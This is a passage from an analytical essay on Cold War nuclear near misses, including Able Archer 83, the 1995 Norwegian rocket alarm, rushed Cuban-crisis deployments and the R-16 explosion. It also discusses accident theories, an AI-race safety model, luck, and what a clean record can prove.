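The advisory board investigated after Perroots's complaint and reported in February 1990. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviet Union, and it thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a ...". The board had read hundreds of American documents and held more than 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials. It admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

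Nate Jones, who worked at the National Security Archive and helped get the report declassified, goes further in his book *Able Archer 83*. He argues that Soviet leaders feared the exercise might be a real attack and were preparing for one. All but one of the documents he collected are Western.

Miles argues that there was no war scare. He draws on East German and Czechoslovak intelligence files, records of the Politburo (the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee) and interviews with Soviet officers and officials. The East German military knew Able Archer's script in advance and wrote that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise is barely over a page long. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed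 only domestic business. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise began its nuclear phase, when officers who feared a disguised attack should have been most alert.

He also challenges Gordievsky's testimony, on which many accounts of the scare depend. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram sent to KGB stations on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. No copy has been found, and KGB officers who served in Washington at the time do not remember such a telegram.

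Miles is persuasive about the Soviet leadership. The Politburo records date from the time, and many former officials from different services agree. The officials had some reason to deny that they had panicked, and they were mostly speaking years later, but a plan to strike first would have had to involve the Politburo, and there is no sign that it discussed the exercise. Miles's case is weaker on the air alert. Perroots stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert, so the intercepts are independent evidence that something unusual was happening. The State Department published the memorandum in February 2021, after Miles's article had appeared. A month later Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, still rejected the idea of a scare.

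The alert doesn't settle whether the Soviet government expected an attack. American analysts argued in 1984 that a government expecting one would have alerted far more than selected air units. The board replied that the analysts had never worked out what Soviet precautions would look like. Perroots suspected that the United States had not looked hard enough for a wider alert. Miles adds that some Soviet missile bases did raise their readiness, but that their officers said this was because of the national holiday, when they thought an attack was more likely. He regards the whole response as normal signalling between two wary alliances.

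Even the dates of Able Archer 83 are disputed. In the British report, it ran from 2 to 11 November, and Perroots remembered it starting on the 3rd. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) rejects the earlier start based on an American after-action report, and Miles writes that the scenario ran from 7 to 11 November. If the later dates are right, Soviet aircraft went on alert several days before the exercise proper, perhaps because of its preliminary messages or the larger exercises around it.

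Soviet staff officers worried that exercises were becoming too realistic. A February 1984 article in the General Staff's confidential journal, posted by the National Security Archive, says that in NATO's 1983 exercises it was "difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for aggression. This is good evidence that an exercise could be misread, but it doesn't show that anyone misread Able Archer.

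The State Department's historians concluded that the Soviet military "unquestionably reacted to Able Archer differently than to previous NATO exercises", but that the reason remains unclear. The department removed their fifteen pages on the subject from its official history in 2025, after a court ruled that the CIA could withhold Perroots's original memorandum. The most useful evidence would be Kutakhov's order, with his reasons for it, and records of how the same air units behaved during Able Archer in 1981 and 1982. If they also armed their aircraft with nuclear weapons in those years, Miles would be right that the alert was routine. If the 1983 order referred to a possible surprise attack, the board would be closer to the truth, even if the Politburo never heard of the order.

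On current evidence, Soviet air commanders took unusual and potentially dangerous precautions, but no Soviet leader is known to have considered a first strike. Whether Able Archer was a near miss therefore depends on what would have followed an American alert, which never happened.

### A research rocket in a quiet year

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on the Norwegian coast, to study the northern lights. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident missile from an American submarine, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian officers who watched for missiles. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who told reporters the next day that he had for the first time used his "little black case", the briefcase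 that connected him to his nuclear commanders.

Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, considered this the first time a leader had opened such a briefcase in response to a perceived threat. Other specialists take the episode less seriously. In the BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026), Pavel Podvig, who also studied the June 1980 false alarms, gives it "three out of 10" and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the day after. The Russian nuclear expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger, "none at all". According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence of danger, since he may have wanted to look in command.

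Russian officials quickly recognised the mistake, and good relations with the United States probably helped. They had little reason to expect an attack in 1995, whereas Stanislav Petrov's superiors had several reasons to expect one in September 1983, when the satellites he monitored indicated five missiles. The rocket was also easier to identify as harmless than Able Archer. It was alone and flew north towards Svalbard, so radar operators could see within minutes that it was not heading for Russia. Able Archer lasted for days, and during that time no radar could have proved that it was only an exercise.

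## New weapons put into service during a crisis

Several Cold War near misses involved equipment that had only just entered service. The Thule radar had barely begun operating when it misidentified the Moon as Soviet missiles. The Oko satellites had been operating for less than a year when Stanislav Petrov's computer reported a launch. B-59's nuclear torpedo had been aboard for about a month when Captain Savitsky is said to have ordered it readied.

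New equipment usually has undiscovered faults, and its crews have had little practice with it. A crisis gives them less time to find the faults and more reason to tolerate the ones they know about. In October 1962 the US Air Force rushed a new missile and an improvised warning system into service within days of each other, so the Cuban missile crisis is a good case for testing whether combining new equipment with tension is especially dangerous.

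### The first Minuteman missiles

The Air Force was in a hurry to deploy the Minuteman even before the crisis. Engineers had found a flaw in its first stage that cut its range from 6,300 miles to 4,300, too short to reach the Soviet Union from the planned base in California. Rather than wait six months to a year for a redesign, the Air Force moved the first missiles 600 miles north to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana (Hallsell, 2021, *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*).

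At Malmstrom, each group of ten silos had an underground control centre with a crew of two. A launch normally needed the crews of two centres, but builders had finished only one when the crisis began.

SAC's commander, General Power, asked the commander at Malmstrom, Colonel Burton Andrus, whether he could get his first ten missiles ready and find a way to launch them. Andrus's men wired the essential part of a second launch unit into the one finished control centre. Two crews there could then fire the missiles by turning four keys at once. The first Minuteman went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October, "Black Saturday", and all ten were on alert five days later. Contractors had installed the equipment but had not finished testing it, and the maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead.

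A launch still needed four people, but all four were now in the same room. A garbled message or a rumour that convinced one crew would probably convince the other, so the extra keys gave less protection against a mistaken launch.

Scott Sagan brought the episode to public attention in the 1990s. In Connor's newspaper report on his research, *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Sagan says that officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them independently. The headline goes too far if it means that the officers seized control of the missiles. Power had told Andrus to find a way to launch them. The new wiring gave the crews no authority to fire without orders, but it did remove a physical obstacle to unauthorised use.

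SAC also worried about accidental use and asked for an immediate technical check. The missiles passed, but their heavy silo lids stayed closed, disconnected and locked by hand, so that a missile that fired by accident would explode inside its silo. If a real launch order had come, maintenance men would first have had to reconnect the explosive charges that opened the lids and then escape by truck, so the missiles could not have launched within the thirty seconds that Air Force Secretary Zuckert had promised Kennedy. Locking the lids was a sensible precaution, although an explosion in a silo with a nuclear warhead in it would still have been a serious accident. Andrus later said that being 99% sure of avoiding an inadvertent launch was "not good enough" when the alternative might be a world war.

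The military gain was small. SAC already had about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready, so ten Minuteman warheads added about a third of one percent, and only one of the ten was on alert on the most dangerous day of the crisis. SAC's airborne bombers were already safe from an attack on their runways, which weakens the argument supporters could make that the Minuteman was harder to destroy than a bomber on the ground.

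### The Moorestown radar

The United States had pointed its missile-warning radars north, towards the Soviet Union, so when it discovered the missiles in Cuba, it could not detect a launch from the south. Strategic Air Command needed warning of a launch to get its bombers off the ground in time. The Air Force quickly set up an emergency system, code-named Falling Leaves, which relied mainly on a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey. Sagan reconstructed how the system worked from logbooks, unit histories and interviews, and *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) quotes his findings at length.

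The Moorestown radar began watching Cuba on 24 October. The Air Force planned to check its reports against two other radars, but technicians had to adapt both first. The radar at Laredo, Texas, started work on the night of 28 October, so for the first four days the Air Force had no second radar to check Moorestown's reports against. A task force took over the radar at Thomasville, Alabama, before dawn on 30 October, according to *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis, October-December 1962*, an official history that McMullen, Volan and colleagues, the command's own historians, wrote soon afterwards.

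The Pentagon had considered whether American test launches might alarm Soviet and Cuban forces, and it postponed a Thor launch on 24 October because the missile would have passed over Cuba. Apparently nobody considered whether a test might also alarm the American radar operators at Moorestown. On the afternoon of 26 October, a Titan II took off from Florida towards the South Atlantic, and the operators did not know it was coming. They expected at most five minutes between detecting a missile from Cuba and its impact in the southern United States. It took them a few tense minutes to see that this one was flying away to the south-east.

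An officer flew to Florida to make sure the radar sites would hear about launches in advance, and American missile tests seem to have caused no more alarms. Sagan calls this rapid learning and credits the operators with recognising a friendly missile without a second radar. But the new procedure dealt only with unannounced launches, the cause that had just been discovered.

On the morning of 28 October, Moorestown's operators told NORAD that a nuclear attack would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. *Attack on Tampa*, a brief account from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, attributes the warning to a simulation tape that was playing when a satellite appeared on the instruments. The operators soon found the mistake, and there was no explosion at 9:02. Later that day, an unidentified object over Georgia turned out to be another satellite.

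None of these accounts describes anyone preparing to retaliate, and a single missile aimed at Tampa would have been an unlikely way to start a nuclear war. But Kennedy had publicly promised six days earlier that any nuclear missile from Cuba would bring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Officers who believed the report would have had only a few minutes to tell him that one had been launched.

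The two backup radars were weak checks even after they started operating. At Laredo, poorly trained contractors ran the control centre, and the displays had come from Alaska without maintenance instructions. Nobody could quickly test whether the system was accurate. Thomasville was out of action for more than 16% of the emergency. In the first days, classified messages between the station and its headquarters took over two hours, although the station had a direct telephone line to NORAD's warning centre.

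Sagan found at least three serious false warnings in the operators' logbooks for Falling Leaves. The Air Force's official report on the system recorded none and recommended setting it up again in any future superpower crisis.

### The R-16 explosion

A Soviet accident two years earlier killed far more people, although it involved neither a nuclear warhead nor an international crisis. On 24 October 1960 a new ICBM, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan as engineers prepared it for its first test flight. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted the missile to fly before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November.

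The R-16 burned two liquids that ignite on contact. Both were corrosive, so the rocket could not stay fuelled for long, and draining it would have meant a long overhaul. When a leak and electrical faults appeared on 23 October, Nedelin had engineers repair the rocket with its tanks full. He sat on a chair nearby while many people worked around it.

Investigators traced the explosion to a device that sent commands to the rocket's systems in a fixed order. It was in the wrong position after earlier tests, and as technicians turned it back to the start, it passed the setting that fired the second-stage engine. The engine could fire only because it had both power and propellant. To be ready for launch, the crew had already connected the rocket's batteries and opened the seals that held the propellant back. The engine fired downwards into the full tanks of the first stage. Nedelin and more than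 seventy others died. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had been killed in an air crash and kept the accident secret for almost thirty years.

Any one of the engine's safeguards would probably have prevented the explosion if it had still been in place. The crew had to remove them before a launch, but because of the deadline they did so while people were still making repairs. The haste did not save time, since the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961.

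### How small changes multiply

These cases suggest a simple way to think about the danger. The expected number of harmful events is the number of operations, multiplied by the errors per operation, multiplied by the share of errors that nobody catches in time. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Quiet period | Crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times |
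| Errors per operation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| Share of errors not caught | 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| Expected harmful events | 0.001 | 0.3 | 300 times |

None of the three factors rises more than tenfold, but together they make harm 300 times as likely. There is evidence that all three increased in October 1962. Operations increased sharply. On 22 October the Air Defense Command sent 161 interceptors with full loads of nuclear weapons to sixteen other bases, some of which were unprepared. McMullen and colleagues write that the command had never ordered such a flight before. Errors became more likely as untrained contractors operated unfamiliar radar displays and men at Malmstrom worked sixteen-hour days. Errors were also harder to catch, because Moorestown had no second radar and Malmstrom had no second control centre.

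The last factor is the easiest to overlook, because a missing check makes no difference on an ordinary day. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that only one or two things went wrong in most past nuclear incidents, while an accidental launch or explosion would have required several failures. It argues that the pressure of a crisis makes the remaining safeguards more likely to fail too.

Even in the hypothetical crisis, people would complete 999 out of 1,000 operations without an error and catch nine out of ten errors. An expected 0.3 harmful events means roughly a 26% chance of at least one, so about three in four such crises would end without harm. Officials could conclude after any of those three that the haste had been safe. The favourable report on Falling Leaves is what we'd expect from people whose risky episode had ended well.

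### Why rivals accept the risk

A commander who rushes a new system into service immediately gains another missile on alert or a radar that covers a gap. An accident is only a possibility, and other people would suffer much of the harm. If he waits and the enemy attacks, his decision will look inexcusable.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that governments make a similar mistake on a larger scale. He accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better weapons than its rivals, but says superiority is not the same as security. New military technologies are complex, hard to understand and interact in ways nobody planned, so he expects accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage. A better weapon may deter an attack without preventing accidents. Rivals also tend to acquire the same technology, sometimes with lower safety standards,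 and each country is then at risk from the other's mistakes as well as its own, as the American crews hunting B-59 were.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a mathematical model of why competitors cut corners. They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they say that it can apply to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage. It works as follows:

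- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins the race.
- The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

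The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all the teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of that reduction divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But its project also becomes more dangerous by the same small amount, which matters only if it wins, with probability 1 / *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety (*s* = 1) if that comes to more than 1.

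If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and the size of its lead determines how safely it wins. To overtake it, the second team would have to be less safe by the full lead. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With enmity at its maximum of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

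The chances of disaster in this table follow from the authors' equations:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger μ, because a team then gains less ground by skimping on safety. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

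Surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leading team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety. But the model assumes that whatever the teams know is true. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. A mistaken belief like that could lead the side that is actually ahead to take needless risks.

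Ignorance may also be dangerous for reasons that the model leaves out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety. But they warn that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two countries could disagree about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. Secrecy might therefore make developers more careful but also make war more likely. The model doesn't include war, so it can't be used to compare these two effects.

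The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a reader objected that developers need some safety for their product to work at all. The R-16 supports this objection, since skipping precautions destroyed the rocket and delayed the programme. The model doesn't fit the Cuban crisis very well either, because it describes a race with a single winner, whereas a missile that reaches its silo second can still deter an attack. Andrus's orders from SAC explain his choices better than a race to finish first does.

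### When haste did no harm

The Air Force could defend the risks it took in October 1962 by pointing out that no Minuteman launched by accident and that Moorestown's operators corrected every known false warning. Waiting for all three radars would also have left the United States without any warning of a launch from Cuba until the end of the month. A single unreliable radar was arguably better than none, as long as officers treated its reports with suspicion.

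The Army's HAWK anti-aircraft missile was a clearer success. The Army rushed it to southern Florida that autumn, where it had not taken part in air defence before. In an exercise on 27 November, its radar detected all twelve fighter-bombers but missed two other aircraft. McMullen and colleagues call the deployment "an unqualified success" and report that crews solved the problems of the hurried set-up, such as a missing radar screen at Key West, before they became serious. We should discount that praise a little, because the official report on Falling Leaves was also favourable. Still, a simple conventional missile was probably easier to deploy safely than a nuclear one with half its controls missing.

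Delay also had drawbacks. In early summer, the Air Force asked the Department of Defense to approve stationing F-104 interceptors in Florida. The department put off a decision until mid-October and then refused. According to the official history, the aircraft would have been ready for the crisis if the department had approved the plan in July. The harm was modest in this case because the Navy had interceptors that it could move almost at once.

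Slow preparation can also lead to haste later. Near Miami, planners expected to have new radars for measuring aircraft height by September 1961, but the towers arrived with 235 parts missing, and technicians were still installing the radars when the crisis began. Nobody had planned for missiles from Cuba, so the military had to improvise Falling Leaves. Better preparation would have reduced the gap in the defences and the need to take risks to fill it.

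### Would any busy month look dangerous?

A sceptic might say the Cuban crisis looks dangerous only because so much happened and people wrote so much of it down. It was NORAD's largest and longest air-defence operation up to then, according to an article from the American Historical Association, and NORAD's historians wrote a special study of it. The Air Defense Command's historians were also at work during the crisis.

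Suppose that operations triple, as in the earlier example, but the error rate stays at one in 10,000. If staff normally record one error in ten but record all of them in a crisis, recorded errors would be thirty times as high, even though each operation was as safe as before. A long list of mishaps from October 1962 is therefore poor evidence that people were making more errors per operation.

The objection is weaker against the missing safeguards. Malmstrom had one control centre instead of two, and Moorestown had no second radar, regardless of how carefully anyone kept records. Historians also missed some errors, since the official report on Falling Leaves omitted the false warnings recorded in the logbooks.

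It also helps to look at near misses and accidents outside the crisis:

| | During a crisis or high tension | In quieter times |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Minuteman and Moorestown, 1962; B-59's torpedo, 1962; Oko satellites, 1983 | Thule radar, 1960; R-16, 1960 |
| Familiar equipment | Charles Maultsby's U-2 flight, 1962 | Damascus, 1980; Norwegian rocket, 1995 |

Old equipment can also have serious accidents. The Titan II had been in service for about seventeen years when a dropped socket led to the explosion of one near Damascus, Arkansas. The top left box has the most entries, but that proves little, because writers on nuclear danger have searched the Cuban crisis much more thoroughly than other periods. It is also not known how many operations in each box ended without incident.

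During Falling Leaves, Moorestown watched Cuba for about five weeks, so we can compare its early days with its later ones. All three false warnings that we can date came in the first five days. In a comment below Kelly's article, a man who says he operated the Thomasville radar remembers another, but he gives no date. We would expect this early cluster if the main problem was inexperience. Political tension also eased after 28 October, which may explain part of the improvement. But SAC stayed on high alert for almost four more weeks, and on the available evidence Moorestown kept watching for most of that time without another false warning.

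## Was it good design or luck?

None of these crashes, false alarms and hurried deployments caused a nuclear explosion or led a government to fire a nuclear weapon by mistake. Officials tended to credit the safeguards, while many critics credited luck. The difference matters for any new weapon because good design is more likely than luck to prevent the next accident.

### Two theories of accidents

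The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes his conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

Perrow argued that part failures, which happen in every system, lead to disaster when the system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, there is "no slack or buffer or give" between the parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex, but a problem in one department rarely spreads quickly to others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. Perrow expected serious accidents in systems with both properties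 and called them "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

In nuclear forces on alert, a hidden fault can quickly set off a response far away. In June 1980 a cheap chip corrupted messages that NORAD's staff could not see, and within two minutes bomber crews 500 miles away were on their way to start their engines.

High-reliability theory comes from studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its supporters think a well-run organisation can compensate for people's mistakes. Two of them, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, advise managers to treat small anomalies as warnings, distrust convenient explanations and defer to whoever knows most about a problem.

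Scott Sagan set the two theories side by side in a table that Borrie, in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces. In simplified form, they differ as follows:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | Leaders can put it first | It competes with other goals |
| Backups | They make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
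| Who should decide | People close to the problem, who can react to surprises | Complex systems need local judgement, but tightly coupled ones need central control |
| Training | Constant practice keeps operations reliable | Nobody can rehearse an accident that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from mistakes and simulations | Blame and faulty reports distort the lessons |

American nuclear forces should have been a favorable case for high-reliability theory, the optimists' view. They had plenty of money, strict discipline and constant practice, and political leaders cared about their safety. If the theory is right, their backups should have caught errors without causing new ones, and officials should have investigated those errors honestly. Perrow's theory suggests that some accidents would begin in the safeguards themselves and that officials would miss or bury some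 of the lessons.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared these predictions with formerly classified American records. Nuclear weapons were a difficult case for the pessimists because their public safety record looked excellent. But Sagan found a history of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the American system better. A summary of his argument, *Limits of safety* (1995), gives three reasons.

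First, extra safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures. NORAD's filler messages, which transmitted the false attack warning of June 1980, and the bomber that could have crashed into the Thule radar were both meant as safety checks. Backups can also make people overconfident, as the Joint Chiefs' faith in a bomb's four safety mechanisms suggests.

Tight coupling is the second reason. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that signs of attack from any two of them justified a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already have supplied one of the two signs, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could have been enough. Because NORAD also worried about sabotage, in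 a crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

Sagan's third reason is that people and organisations have their own interests, which limit what they learn. The official report on Falling Leaves, the improvised radar watch on Cuba, is the clearest case, because it left out the false warnings. Other goals also competed with safety. Borrie notes that the United States kept its ageing Titan missiles in service longer than was safe because it wanted to trade them away in arms control talks.

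Sagan argued that people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely should have to prove it, and should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". He did not claim that a nuclear accident was imminent.

### What the optimists can answer

Todd La Porte, who had led some of the best-known high-reliability studies, replied to Sagan in 1994 in *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that his group had described how a few unusual organisations kept accidents rare, and had not promised that good management could prevent them for ever.

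Some of the evidence also favours the optimists. Independent sensor data showed within minutes that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, and NORAD then corrected the known problems. During the Cuban crisis, the Moorestown radar operators began to receive advance notice of missile tests after one had surprised them. High-reliability researchers describe these kinds of backups and learning.

The engineer Nancy Leveson falls between the two camps. She accepts much of Perrow's account of how systems fail but is more confident that better engineering and management can help. The strong links and weak links in American warheads support her view. By making safety depend on a few predictable parts, Sandia's engineers left fewer interactions that mattered, which is a sensible answer to Perrow's worry about complexity.

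High-reliability theory has more trouble explaining failures in quiet periods, when constant practice is supposed to keep standards high. Lewis and colleagues recount that in August 2007 a bomber crew, apparently unaware of what they were carrying, flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles without authorisation from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. No crisis was rushing anyone at the time. A defender of the theory could answer that the Air Force no longer met the conditions for high reliability because it had stopped giving nuclear work enough priority.

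That answer may be correct, but it shows how hard the theories are to test. An optimist can blame any accident on bad management, and a pessimist can say of any clean record that the accident has not happened yet. Neither theory predicts how often accidents should happen. Testing is harder still because high-reliability researchers mostly studied organisations with good records, while Sagan looked for failures.

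Sagan's evidence still shows that a clean record can hide serious weaknesses, though not that a nuclear accident is inevitable. To judge how likely one was, we need to know how close these episodes came to disaster.

### Were they really close calls?

The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945. He argues that luck does not explain why none ended in catastrophe. With rare exceptions, he says, the people in charge were careful and responsible, and the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical. He suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

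Tertrais has a good case against the more dramatic stories, because the evidence for the vote on B-59 and the "full alert" of November 1979 is poor. Even after the false alarms that did happen, many people would have had to make further mistakes before anyone launched a missile.

Lewis and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, writing that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", averted disaster on several occasions. They are right to stress individuals, but disobedience does not describe the best-known cases very well. Stanislav Petrov was doing his job, Vasily Arkhipov was using a power the rules gave him, and General Perroots gave advice his commander had asked for.

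Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of that report, has since studied luck as a subject in its own right. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) points out that political and military leaders have long talked about nuclear luck but that scholars had never properly defined it. In an interview with CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, he distinguishes the cases that control can explain from those that "required something else", which he calls luck. His team found cases in which technical failures and breaches of protocol had averted a catastrophe, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, and such cases are hardly evidence of good design.

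Robert McNamara, defense secretary during the Cuban crisis, later said, "It was luck that prevented nuclear war." *Absolutely Uncontrollable Weapons* quotes him as adding that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational and still came close to destroying their societies. He is a good witness to how little Washington controlled that week, but a poorer one on how close any particular crew came to firing, since the Americans did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

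### What luck means

Following Pelopidas, we can call an outcome lucky if the controls in place did not ensure it. One test is to imagine changing something that no procedure had fixed, such as who was on duty or where an aircraft crashed. If the change could have led to disaster, luck played a part.

| Episode | What prevented harm | Did the controls secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, November 1979 | Sensor data contradicted the screens | Mostly: other officers would have had the same data |
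| Goldsboro, 1961 | A switch stayed at "safe" | Partly: switches of that kind had moved by accident elsewhere |
| Thule, 1968 | The bomber missed the radar station | No |
| B-59, 1962 | Arkhipov helped to calm the captain | Partly: his consent was required, but only because he happened to be aboard |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Petrov judged the warning false | Partly: his superiors would also have assessed it |
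| Able Archer, 1983 | Perroots advised against an alert | No: he did not know about the Soviet nuclear preparations in Poland |

An outcome can depend on luck even when it was likely. Someone who plays one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver has a five-in-six chance of surviving, but only luck saves him. Likewise, a bomber in trouble near Thule was much more likely to crash on the ice than into the radar station. Pelopidas can therefore be right that controls did not ensure some of the outcomes, while Tertrais is right that most of the incidents did not come close to nuclear war.

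Their main disagreement is about the role of prudent people. Tertrais treats prudence as a safeguard that worked. That is reasonable if training and selection would have led another officer to act the same way, as they probably would have in November 1979. It is less convincing for Able Archer, because Perroots was unsure what he would have advised if he had known more.

*Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) treats the argument over which cases were close calls as irrelevant to its purpose, which is to understand how complexity affects decisions. An incident that never came close to war can reveal a bad procedure, but estimating the probability of a disaster requires judging how close each case came.

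### What a clean record can prove

There has been no accidental nuclear detonation in the 81 years since 1945. Suppose that the chance of one is the same every year, *p*, and that the years are independent. The chance of 81 clean years is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. If *p* were any higher, a record this clean would have been less than 5% likely, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the true figure is below about 3.6%.

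The limit is not reassuring, because a yearly chance of 3.6% would mean about a 31% chance of an accidental detonation in any ten years. The record is barely consistent with that figure, but it is also consistent with a yearly chance of one in a million. Strategic Air Command flew armed bombers around the clock in some years and none in others, so an average over 81 years may not describe either period well.

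We can do the same calculation for near misses. Lewis and colleagues list thirteen cases. If each had the same independent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance that all thirteen would end safely is as follows:

| Chance of nuclear use in each case | Chance that all thirteen end safely |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 21% | 5% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against an average chance much above 21%. But if each case had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of them did. A 5% chance of nuclear war is very high for a single incident, even though the people on duty would nearly always see it end safely.

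Removing the five cases that were mainly about escalation leaves eight. That weakens the evidence and raises the upper limit on the risk in each case from 21% to about 31%. If there were really a hundred comparable cases, most of them still secret, the limit would fall to about 3%, because all hundred would have ended safely.

The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete sample, and suggests that a fuller list could help set a lower bound on nuclear risk. Adding secret cases to the list would show that things went wrong more often than we thought, but also that more of those failures ended without disaster. In all three versions of the calculation, the clean record allows at most about three expected disasters over the whole period. To learn more than that, we need details of how each case unfolded, so we can judge whether one more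 failure would have led to a launch.

### The historians who would not be here

These calculations treat the clean record as ordinary evidence, but a large enough nuclear war would have killed many of the people who might now be studying it. Pelopidas argues that scholars have neglected this problem, which he calls a "survivability bias".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 planets like ours each had a 50% chance of nuclear war during their first 81 years with nuclear weapons, and that a war leaves only a tenth as many historians. About 500 planets would stay peaceful and have ten times as many historians as the other 500, so about 91% of all the historians would find no nuclear war in their planet's records. If the planets had been perfectly safe, 100% would. A historian who thinks of himself as a random member of this group can hardly tell from the absence of war in his records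 whether his planet is dangerous or safe.

Philosophers disagree about whether he should think that way. He could instead ask only how likely his own planet was to avoid war. That chance is 50% if planets are dangerous and 100% if they are safe, so the absence of war there would be fairly good evidence that planets are safe.

The effect of survivorship bias also depends on the kind of disaster. If the bomb at Goldsboro had exploded, it would have killed a great many people in North Carolina, but historians elsewhere would have survived to write about it. Survivorship bias therefore barely affects the evidence from the absence of accidental detonations. It matters much more for a full-scale war that began with a false alarm. It matters least for small failures, such as Sandia's thirty or so safety switches that moved by accident, because they killed nobody who could have recorded them. Records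 of such failures are a better guide to danger than the absence of a catastrophe.

### Adding up the steps to a mistaken launch

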